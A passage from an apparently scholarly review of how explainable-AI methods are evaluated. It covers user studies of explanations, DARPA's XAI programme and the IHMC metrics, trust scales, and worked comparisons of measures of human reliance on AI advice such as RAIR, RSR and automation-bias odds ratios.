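The second experiment, with 750 people, divided all the prices by ten to match typical American home prices and had similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before seeing the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, visible weights again made participants worse at correcting the model, but the effect was not significant when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a screen full of numbers distracts people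 from unusual features of the case.

The hypotheses were registered in advance, and the result on ordinary apartments held in all three experiments that tested it, which is strong evidence that people can understand a model better without using it better. The evidence on mistakes is narrower, because it comes from a few strange apartments and from an error that participants could have suspected from the description alone. Showing the weights might help more when only the weights reveal a mistake, for example if a loan model gave applicants higher scores for missing payments.

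Predicting a model's output is one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's simplified tasks. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared this task with real decisions in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). They showed people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, explained its answers either by showing four photographs of similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

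On the simplified task, 183 people were told the true answer and predicted what the AI would say. They were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained its answers with examples or with ingredient lists, and 62% of them said they would rather use the AI that showed examples. In a separate experiment, 65 people saw the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation and judged the meals themselves. In this group, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and participants also trusted the AI more when it used ingredient lists (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44). When the AI's advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. When the advice was right, the difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant.

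Anyone who chose an explanation by asking the people making the decisions would therefore have picked the one that left them more exposed to the AI's errors. Formal scales of user satisfaction may have the same weakness. Scores on the prediction task would have suggested that the choice made no difference. People on that task did prefer the better explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues could not have known which was better until they tested real decisions. They argue that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when making a decision. The comparison involves only one task and two kinds of explanation, although the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

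Neither experiment tested automatic scores for heat maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested three such scores in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 lay participants images with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map from one of two leading methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation. For the correctly labelled images, they compared participants' accuracy with the three scores, all based on how well the heat map matched a box that a person had drawn around the object.

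The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on everyday images, so the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For GradCAM on photographs of dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of images, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

These correlations probably understate the relationship. The experiment guaranteed only two viewers for each image and heat map, so the accuracy figure for a single image could be very noisy, and such noise pushes correlations towards zero. Because the classifier was right about all of these images, the correlations cannot show whether a high-scoring heat map helps people reject a wrong label. They also concern overlap with a person's box, not fidelity.

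One group in the same study saw heat maps from software that highlights the most prominent object in any image without using the classifier, so the maps had no fidelity to the classifier. Yet this group was about as accurate as the others on a mix of images that the classifier had labelled correctly and incorrectly.

| What participants saw with the label | Accuracy, everyday images | Accuracy, dog breeds |
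|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Each group had only about thirty people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. Still, if the heat maps' fidelity had helped these users much, replacing the maps with ones unrelated to the classifier should have hurt their performance more than it did. On dog breeds, users of Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those who saw the unrelated maps.

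The evidence for sparse explanations is stronger when people choose between whole models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The one that scored higher on standard test data (94.0% against 88.6%) relied on accidental clues, such as words in the message headers, and did worse on ordinary websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People who saw explanations of at most six words for each of six posts were good at picking the classifier that would do better on the websites. The study had no comparison group without explanations, but choosing by test accuracy would have led to the wrong classifier. The clues were also easy to recognise as irrelevant, while a bad reason for refusing a loan may be harder to recognise.

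### What a computer can rule out

Automatic measures are fast and repeatable. LIME can explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, so a developer can test thousands of explanations overnight. Another laboratory can then repeat the test exactly. Experiments with lay participants can be inexpensive (the flat payments in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's four experiments come to about $7,300), but they take time to design and run, and doctors or loan officers are harder to recruit.

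Automated tests can also expose explanations that have little to do with the model. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a heat map depends on what a model has learned, erasing what it learned should change the heat map. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network.

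Heat maps from GradCAM and from plain gradients (which show how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output) passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Researchers can conclude without a user study that such maps are useless for finding out what a model has learned.

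The same experiments show that visual clarity can mislead. Maps from another method, Integrated Gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had become random, although their division of pixels into those for and against the prediction no longer bore any relation to the original. Plain gradients passed the tests, but Nguyen and colleagues dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy for people to use.

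Whether an explanation method passes can depend on the details of the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passes a later version, which uses images combining several objects or parts of objects. Passing also does not guarantee that a method is useful. GradCAM passed the original tests but helped Nguyen's participants no more than a map unrelated to the classifier did. Automatic tests are therefore a reasonable way to discard explanations before an experiment with people, but they are a poor substitute for the experiment.

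Many researchers never test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested explanations with people, or 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

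The true share is probably much higher. The search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such experiments, and the search would have missed the papers by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Buçinca, because their abstracts contain none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would bring the figure only to 7%. They also cite Nauta and colleagues, who surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five evaluated their methods with users.

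Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen of the papers did not say how many people took part. Suh and colleagues found that many evaluations simply asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

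## How DARPA's explainable AI programme measured explanations

DARPA's programme expected developers to test their explanations with people. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but argue that researchers have to judge an explanation by how it helps its users. The programme aimed to produce systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage", so its experimenters needed ways to measure understanding, trust and performance.

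### Eleven teams and four conditions

The programme began in May 2017 and was to run for four years, in phases of 18 and 30 months. Eleven teams built explainable systems. Another team, led by the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the developers on their experiments. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

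DARPA set problems in two areas. In data analytics, a system picks out events of interest from a large collection of multimedia data, and an analyst decides which to report or pursue. In autonomy, an operator sends an autonomous vehicle on missions, studies explanations of its behaviour afterwards, and decides which tasks to give it in future. Five teams worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both.

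Strictly speaking, only the analyst is using decision support, judging one recommendation at a time as the loan officer does. The operator won't be there to approve each of the vehicle's decisions, so they have to work out beforehand where the vehicle will do well and where it will fail.

In the first phase, each team chose its own test problem within these areas. This let the teams test explanations on the tasks they had designed them for, but made their results hard to compare or combine.

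The evaluation plan had four conditions:

- People use the explainable system with its explanations switched off.
- They use the same system with full explanations.
- They use it with partial explanations, so that experimenters can see what each part contributes.
- They use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

DARPA included the last condition because it expected a trade-off. Gunning and Aha suggest that the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are often the hardest to explain, so a team might make its system less accurate by making it explainable. Suppose that users get 84% of cases right with the unexplainable system, 80% with the explainable one when its explanations are off, and 83% when they are on. The explanations add three percentage points, but an agency that replaced the old system with the new one would still lose a point. If users also got 83% with partial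 explanations, the parts the team left out were probably not helping.

Participants in all four of these conditions work with an AI, so the design can show whether explained advice improves on unexplained advice, but not whether people do better with the system than alone.

### The IHMC model, link by link

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets out the model that the evaluations used, with a separate measure for each step. In this model, instruction gives users an initial mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works and when it fails. Good and satisfying explanations then improve that understanding, which leads to better performance and to appropriate trust and reliance.

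| Step in the model | Who judges or acts | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | Researchers who did not build the system | Seven yes-or-no questions |
| Satisfaction | Users | Eight statements, rated from 1 to 5 |
| Mental model | Users | Predicting the AI's outputs, describing how it works, and similar tasks |
| Performance | Users and AI together | Success and speed on the task |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Users | Eight statements, rated from 1 to 5 at several points |

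Hoffman and colleagues distinguish an explanation's goodness, which other researchers can judge before anyone uses the system, from satisfaction, which users report afterwards. An explanation can be clear and precise and still not answer the user's question. For example, an officer who wants to know how to avoid the system's failures will learn little about that from a chart showing why it refused one applicant.

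The goodness checklist has seven questions. They cover whether the explanation helps the reader understand and use the system, whether it is satisfying, detailed enough and complete enough, and whether it conveys how accurate and how trustworthy the system is. None covers whether the explanation is true, which is surprising because Hoffman (2019) lists fidelity first among the criteria for good explanations found in the literature. A fluent and detailed account of something the model never computed could pass on all seven questions.

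Most of the questions also closely resemble statements on the satisfaction scale, so the two instruments differ mainly in who fills them in and when. The checklist does have a practical advantage when there are many explanations to evaluate. *Position* (2020) argues that satisfaction ratings are reasonable for assessing one or a few explanations, but that larger evaluations will need better methods of judging goodness.

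**From satisfaction to a better mental model.** The satisfaction scale measures how well users *feel* they understand the system. Hoffman and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of their paper, adds that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is patchy or wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure users' mental models separately.

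Researchers can test users' understanding of an AI system in many ways. In a prediction task, users say what the AI will do with a new case, preferably with a confidence rating and a reason. Users can also think aloud as they work, draw a diagram of the system, or look for mistakes planted in an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method because the methods can give conflicting results. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting what it would do.

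To score a written description, a researcher breaks it into propositions and compares them with an expert's. The team's example is an explanation of a car's cruise control that contains six propositions, such as that a magnet is mounted on the drive shaft. A user who mentions three of the six gets 50% for completeness. That percentage does not fall if the user also believes several false things about cruise control, so a researcher would need to count errors as well. (The expert's explanation in this example has the same magnet, electric motor and mention of engine speed as one that the team elsewhere uses as a specimen of a bad explanation.)

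Researchers outside IHMC have used these measures, for example in *GANterfactual*, which compared ways of explaining an AI that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Participants predicted how the AI would classify an X-ray, then described what they thought it focused on when it predicted pneumonia and when it predicted healthy lungs. They also completed the satisfaction scale.

Hoffman and colleagues say a primary hypothesis of the field is that people who perform well have good mental models, but they warn researchers not to take this for granted. They cite work by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well even though their understanding of it was limited or wrong. By contrast, participants in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues understood the simpler apartment-price model better but did not use it better.

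Testing mental models takes a lot of work, so Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving the tasks to a representative group of 10 to 12 participants. If the people with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone. That seems optimistic, because with 12 people even a correlation of 0.5 would not be statistically significant. Such a small group could easily miss a real relationship or suggest one that doesn't exist.

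Hoffman and colleagues propose measuring performance by counting successes in a fixed time, or the cases users need before they reach a set standard. They also suggest that the most powerful test of a system may be how readily people adopt it. However, adoption is a poor test of appropriate reliance, because people may adopt a system that misleads them. Hoffman and colleagues themselves expect many users to be willing to adopt a system whose explanations are shallow.

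**From a better mental model to appropriate trust and reliance.** In the IHMC account, users learn when to trust a system by exploring it, particularly on cases near the limits of what it can do. Hoffman and colleagues want users to know "whether, when, and why" to trust it, and when to mistrust it. This is close to telling the 22 cases from the 12 in the earlier example. They offer a questionnaire for trust, but no count of how often users follow right advice and reject wrong advice. An experimenter needs that count to establish whether reliance is appropriate.

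Under this model, explanations can also do harm. Hoffman and colleagues point out that an explanation can overwhelm people with detail or make them reluctant to reveal how little they know, which suppresses curiosity and leaves a flawed mental model in place. They propose giving users who request an explanation a short checklist of reasons for asking, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or having been surprised by what it did. Many experiments cannot collect these reasons because they show everyone an explanation, whether or not they want one.

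### A trust scale for repeated use

The trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend has eight statements, mostly adapted from earlier scales for automation. Users rate their agreement with statements such as "I am confident in the [tool]", "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" and "I like using the system for decision making". One statement is about speed, and one, "I am wary of the [tool]", is negative.

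A high score on this scale can be a sign of poor calibration. One statement is "I can count on it to be correct all the time", and a user who knows that the AI is right 80 times in 100 should disagree. If an explanation helps users learn where the AI fails, they should agree less with this statement and more with the one about being wary, so their trust score could fall as their calibration improves.

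Hoffman and colleagues also want any measure of trust to detect mistrust and distrust, but only one of the eight statements in their scale is negative, which may not be enough. They did not test the finished scale, but infer that it is reliable from its overlap with the scale by Jian and colleagues and its similarity to another. The later test by Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues weakens this inference because it suggested that the Jian scale measures trust and distrust as two separate things.

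The best advice in "Metrics for Explainable AI: Challenges and Prospects" is to measure trust repeatedly during a task. The existing scales it reviews all treat trust as a fixed state, to be measured after people have finished the task. The paper recommends asking a few of the questions after individual cases or explanations, and giving the full scale partway through and again at the end.

They describe a user who starts out sceptical and comes to trust the system because of a good explanation. The system then misclassifies an image in a way no human would, and the user stops believing any of its classifications, including the correct ones. Further explanations and experience bring the user to an appropriate level of trust. A questionnaire at the end would record only that final level, so the user would look the same as someone whose trust had never changed. Repeated ratings would show the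 fall and the recovery, but the experimenter would still have to compare them with the system's performance at the time to find out whether each change was appropriate.

The journal version goes further and criticises the idea of calibration itself for treating trust as a single state that settles at one ideal value. This criticism is fair for studies that reduce trust to one final score, but less fair to Lee and See, whose notion of specificity already allows the right level of trust to vary between functions and over time. *Measures for explainable AI* also calls the model of explanation "deficient" as psychology, but keeps it as a guide to what researchers should measure.

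### Thirty-five raters and eight volunteers

Hoffman and colleagues ran two small studies to validate the satisfaction scale. In the first, at a DARPA meeting of researchers in the field, 35 people rated each of nine draft statements as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The team combined these ratings into an index from −1 to +1, which is above zero when more than half of the raters approve.

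The index counted "useful" together with "essential", so a statement that every rater called useful and none called essential would get a perfect score. The average was still 0.43 for two of the four reported groups of raters, below the 0.50 threshold the team cites. The team accepted this because they considered their sample relatively large. Most of the raters were researchers, many of them computer scientists, rather than people who would have to rely on the systems.

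Many raters found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the team dropped it. It was the only statement that a satisfied user should disagree with. The remaining eight are all favourable, so someone who agrees with everything out of politeness or haste gets the highest possible score.

The second study tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC rated the explanations. The good ones averaged 42.75 (standard deviation 3.40) and the bad ones 30.00 (standard deviation 11.46).

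The paper reports this difference as F(1,6) = .455, p < .08. F compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them, and a value of 0.455 would give a p of about 0.5. The likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If four people rated the good explanations and four rated the bad ones, as the printed degrees of freedom suggest, the averages and standard deviations give

F = (42.75 − 30.00)² / [(3.40² + 11.46²) / 4] = 162.6 / 35.7 = 4.55

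which does correspond to a p just under 0.08. The journal version presents the satisfaction scale without these statistics, so it neither confirms nor corrects the figure.

The good explanations averaged 42.75, but eight statements rated from 1 to 5 can add up to at most 40. The volunteers may have used the nine-statement draft, which has a maximum of 45.

Even with the corrected F, the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference is large, and a bigger sample might well have confirmed it, but eight people from the institute that designed the scale are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the scale is valid.

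The study also does not show whether users can recognise an explanation that is convincing but false. The bad explanation of hurricane forecasting describes a computer that looks up past hurricanes and picks the path they most often took. Someone who knows nothing about forecasting could find this explanation satisfying. The team did not report the scores for each topic, so readers cannot tell whether the volunteers found it satisfying.

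The eighth statement on the 2018 scale reads, in part, "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. It is the statement closest to the programme's purpose, but the version of the scale in *Measures for explainable AI* omits it.

### What Oregon State learned from games

The team at Oregon State University worked on autonomy. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarise a series of the team's studies, all based on strategy games, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. The researchers wanted users to be able to judge in which situations they would let the AI play for them.

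In the first study, 124 people watched an AI play a simple game that the team had built. The AI controlled a tank in the middle of four quadrants and chose which one to attack to get the highest score. After a tutorial, participants worked through 14 of its decisions. Each time, they predicted which quadrant it would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received, and commented on it. At the end of the two-hour session, they wrote down how they thought the AI worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

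One group received no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the game the AI was focusing on. A third saw reward bars, which break down the AI's predicted reward for each possible attack by type. For example, two attacks might have the same predicted total, but one might score higher for destroying enemies and the other for limiting damage to the tank. The fourth group saw both saliency maps and reward bars. In DARPA's terms, the first group had no explanation, the second and third had partial explanations, and the fourth had the full explanation.

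Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars had significantly better mental-model scores than the group that saw no explanations. Reward bars helped participants predict the AI's next move more than saliency maps did, but every group predicted some decisions well and others badly. The study found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the session.

The two measures of the user's mental model thus gave different results, as Hoffman and colleagues had warned they might. On the written descriptions alone, the combined explanation would have looked like a success. The predictions were less encouraging, and they are probably closer to what an operator needs, which is to anticipate what the AI will do in the next situation. Participants made each prediction before seeing an explanation of that decision, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier ones.

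Dodge and colleagues wondered whether people struggled to form a coherent model of this AI because it had no coherent model of the game. They built another agent, for a game based on *StarCraft II*, that predicts how the game will develop after each possible move. It chooses a move by searching through a tree of these predictions. The tree is a perfectly faithful explanation because it contains all the reasoning behind each decision, but it is far too large to take in, so users saw only some of its branches.

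The team showed 11 students the branching explanations and used the same interface to show 11 other students explanations of an agent that does not look ahead. They then counted the remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations. Students who saw the branching explanations made 48 such remarks, and the other group made 20. Ten of the 11 students in the first group made at least one, compared with 5 of 11 in the second.

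This shows that people used the tree more, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the AI better. A tree of predictions gives people more to remark on than a single step, and the count included remarks whether or not they were correct. The "bug reports" category (9 against 4) even included remarks that the explanation was confusing.

The last set of studies gave people a procedure for using explanations, because the team had noticed that participants were spending effort on working out how to study the AI as well as on understanding it. The team adapted the procedure from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises and operations. For each decision under review, the user states what should happen, watches what does happen, uses the explanation to say why, and records what they have learned. At the end, the user draws general conclusions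 about the AI.

Experienced players with no background in AI then looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did had significantly better precision (a larger share of the flaws they reported were real) and recall (they found more of the real flaws).

Of the team's measures, finding real flaws is the closest to knowing when to distrust the AI. But both groups had the explanations, so the improvement came from the procedure. The comparison cannot show how much the explanations contributed, or whether the procedure would have worked as well without them. It also does not show which part of the procedure helped. Dodge and colleagues think it is important that users predict the AI's action before seeing it, but they did not test that step separately. People who find flaws may still let the agent play in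 situations it handles badly.

### What DARPA reported in 2021

In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA briefing from July 2021, Turek reports that the programme's user studies had 12,700 participants in total. About 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. The total is far larger than in most of the experiments described so far, but it is spread across many different studies, so it gives weaker evidence on any one question than a single study of that size would.

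The briefing's first takeaway is that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions over those that do not. This preference alone is not evidence that the explanations help. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, most of the people who made real decisions preferred the explanation that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

Turek also reports that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for the explanation to help. This makes sense, since people who already get nearly everything right have little to gain. But the claim is close to circular unless researchers define difficulty beforehand, because they could otherwise dismiss any experiment where explanations didn't help by saying the task was too easy.

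Researchers also found that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can hinder users. Oregon State's experience fits this finding. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest that a screen full of numbers distracts people from what is unusual about a case.

The most important finding for calibration is that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. This could mean that explanations help people catch errors without making them reject good advice, as DARPA hoped, but it could also mean that explanations simply make people more suspicious. In the hundred cases, a user who defers to the AI in half of all disagreements gets 75 right. If an explanation persuades this user never to defer, the user gets 6 more cases right where the AI is wrong, which looks helpful, but 11 fewer where the AI is right, and the total falls to 70.

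The briefing does not give separate results for right and wrong advice, which a reader would need to tell these possibilities apart. It also omits effect sizes, how many studies support each takeaway, how many found no effect, and what counted as "helpful". Its source line cites a May 2019 report on the first phase, so at least some of the conclusions may predate the second phase.

The briefing gives before-and-after figures for a technique called Guided Zoom, which uses explanations to correct an image classifier. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These figures measure the classifier's own accuracy and involve no user judgement.

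In one study of radiologists, an AI that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, explained its diagnoses with examples. The radiologists became better at predicting the AI's answer than at identifying the condition. Turek presents this as a success, and it suggests that they had a good mental model of the AI. But being able to predict the AI's answer doesn't help a radiologist decide whether to follow it unless they also know when it will be wrong.

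The briefing's last takeaway is that letting users advise the AI raises their trust significantly more than explanations alone. The evidence comes from work on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, in which people gave the car written rules containing knowledge missing from its training. According to Turek, this improved both the car's safety and users' trust.

If the car became safer, some increase in trust was appropriate. Whether trust became better calibrated depends on how much trust and safety each changed and how much users trusted the car beforehand. Suppose the car handles 80% of difficult situations safely before the advice and 84% afterwards. Users whose estimate rises from 70% to 84% become better calibrated, while those whose estimate rises from 80% to 95% become worse calibrated. The briefing gives no figures for trust or safety, so it cannot show whether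 calibration improved.

People may also trust a car more because it accepted their advice, whether or not the advice was good. An experimenter could test this by having some people give the car useful rules and others give it rules that don't change how it drives. If trust rose equally in both groups, the rise would not be due to safer driving.

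## Measuring whether people rely on the right advice

Reliance is behaviour, so experimenters can count it directly instead of inferring it from a questionnaire. What they count matters, because several popular measures rise whenever people follow the AI more often, even if the extra advice is wrong.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of a user's final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer. In the hundred cases from earlier, the user and the AI agree on 66 and disagree on 34. Only the AI is right in 22 of the disagreements, and only the user is right in the other 12. Suppose the user keeps every answer on which they agree and switches in 21 of the 34 disagreements. The agreement rate is then 87% and the switch rate is 62%.

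Very different users could produce these two figures. A user who switches to the AI's answer in 21 of the 22 cases where it is right, and in none of the 12 where it is wrong, gets 91 answers right. A user who switches in all 12 cases where the AI is wrong, and in only 9 of the 22 where it is right, gets 67. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who could ask about the AI's advice in a conversation tended to rely on it more, but the increase showed clear signs of over-reliance, which a higher agreement rate alone could not have shown.

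Weight of advice is a measure for numerical estimates, such as prices:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first values an apartment at $200,000, sees the AI's figure of $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. If the apartment sells for $290,000, moving halfway has cut the error from $90,000 to $40,000. If it sells for $190,000, the same move has raised the error from $10,000 to $60,000. The weight is 0.5 either way. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, which would leave it undefined for anyone who ignored the advice.)

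### Why experimenters ask for an answer first

To calculate the switch rate or the weight of advice, experimenters need the user's first judgement, made before seeing the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) argues that measuring appropriate reliance also requires this judgement, since people can agree with an AI without relying on it. In the hundred cases, a user who never looks at the advice still matches it in 58 of the 80 cases where it is right, and so appears to follow 72.5% of the right advice. The same user matches 8 of the 20 wrong answers, and so appears to over-rely on the AI in 40% of those cases.

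Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason. A doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of the AI's advice is in a different ethical position from one who would have missed the disease anyway, even though both make the same final decision.

People who have committed to an answer may defend it, or they may have thought harder about the case and be better able to judge the advice. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) include "self-anchoring" among the biases that affect how much an AI influences people. They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and 15,000 decisions.

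People seem attached to their own answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer, fake news and whether offenders would be rearrested. When people and the AI disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

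These figures don't show how much of the reluctance comes from answering first, since people might be just as reluctant if they saw the advice before answering. If answering first does make people stubborn, two-stage experiments overstate under-reliance in workplaces where the advice is there from the start. Comparisons between explained and unexplained advice are safer because both groups answer first, but they could still be misleading if explanations have less effect on people who have already made up their minds.

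### Eight outcomes under three sets of labels

The first judgement, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares three ways of labelling these outcomes, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views.

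| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
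| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect outcome, left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view ignores the first column and treats every outcome other than over-reliance and under-reliance as appropriate.

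Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view, which covers only the four outcomes that begin with a disagreement. They summarise these in two ratios:

RAIR = switches to right advice / cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = right answers kept / cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and a user who scored 1 on both would handle every disagreement with the AI perfectly. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some of an AI's errors are random, and users can't detect an error when nothing about the case or its explanation indicates one. A user who faces only random errors does best by always following the AI if it is more accurate than they are, and never following it if it is less accurate.

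*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dominance view, which aims to measure how strongly an AI sways human decisions, for better or worse. Its labels are systematic but confusing at first, since "beneficial over-reliance" means following right advice. The first word, "beneficial" or "detrimental", indicates whether the final decision was right. The second part describes what the user did. "Over-reliance" means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, "self-reliance" means keeping one's own answer against the AI's advice, and "under-reliance" means abandoning an answer that the AI shared.

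Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios instead of proportions. As Casolin and colleagues give them, with N for the total number of cases:

automation bias = [DOR / (N − DOR)] × [(N − BSR) / BSR]

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [DSR / (N − DSR)] × [(N − BOR) / BOR]

DOR is the number of cases of detrimental over-reliance, and the other abbreviations follow the same pattern. Automation bias above 1 means that, when the AI disagreed with a right answer, the user gave it up more often than they kept it. Aversion below 1 means that the user accepted the AI's corrections to wrong answers more often than they refused them.

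### When both make the same mistake

The three views differ most on cases where the user and the AI make the same mistake and the user sticks with it. Suppose a loan officer decides to approve an applicant who will default, and the AI also recommends approval. In the traditional view this is over-reliance, although the officer would have approved the loan without any AI. By that definition, even a user who handled all 34 disagreements perfectly would over-rely on 8 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 40%, because the user and the AI made the same mistake in those 8 cases. The figure would be higher if the AI's mistakes were more like the user's own.

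Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the user's first answer and the AI's advice are both right or both wrong. When the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, an observer cannot tell whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves. When the first answer and the advice are both wrong but the user's final answer is right, Schemmer and colleagues regard this as successful collaboration and doubt that it is a form of reliance.

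That sensibly avoids blaming the AI for mistakes it did not cause, but it also misses one way explanations can help. Suppose an explanation shows a loan officer that the AI gave most weight to a salary the applicant has since lost. The officer notices, reconsiders and refuses the loan. This is just what an explanation should help people do, yet it changes neither RAIR nor RSR. Under the dominance view, it counts as beneficial under-reliance, but neither of the two odds ratios includes it. Experimenters who use any of these measures should therefore report separately how often users corrected a mistake they shared with the AI.

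### More right answers, more wrong advice followed

Suppose the user judges the hundred cases twice, once with plain advice and once with explanations, and never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Without explanations, the user switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 22 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 6 of the 12 cases where only the user is right. With explanations, those counts are 20 and 2.

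| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 58 + 15 + 6 = 79 | 58 + 20 + 2 = 80 |
| Agreement rate | 87% | 96% |
| Switch rate | 62% | 88% |
| Accuracy after an initial disagreement | 62% | 65% |
| Over-reliance (traditional), out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) |
| Under-reliance (traditional), out of 80 | 7 (9%) | 2 (3%) |
| RAIR | 15 / 22 = 0.68 | 20 / 22 = 0.91 |
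| RSR | 6 / 12 = 0.50 | 2 / 12 = 0.17 |
| Automation bias | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Detrimental algorithmic aversion | 0.43 | 0.08 |

An experimenter who reported accuracy, RAIR or under-reliance would conclude that the explanations helped, while one who reported RSR, over-reliance or automation bias would conclude that they hurt. Accuracy rises because the user gains five correct answers among the 22 and loses four among the 12. The user would also have scored 80 by always following the AI.

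The odds ratios also depend on N, which includes cases where the user and the AI agreed. If the experimenter dropped those 66 cases, automation bias with explanations would rise from 5.4 to 6.7, even though the user's behavior had not changed. RAIR and RSR would stay the same.

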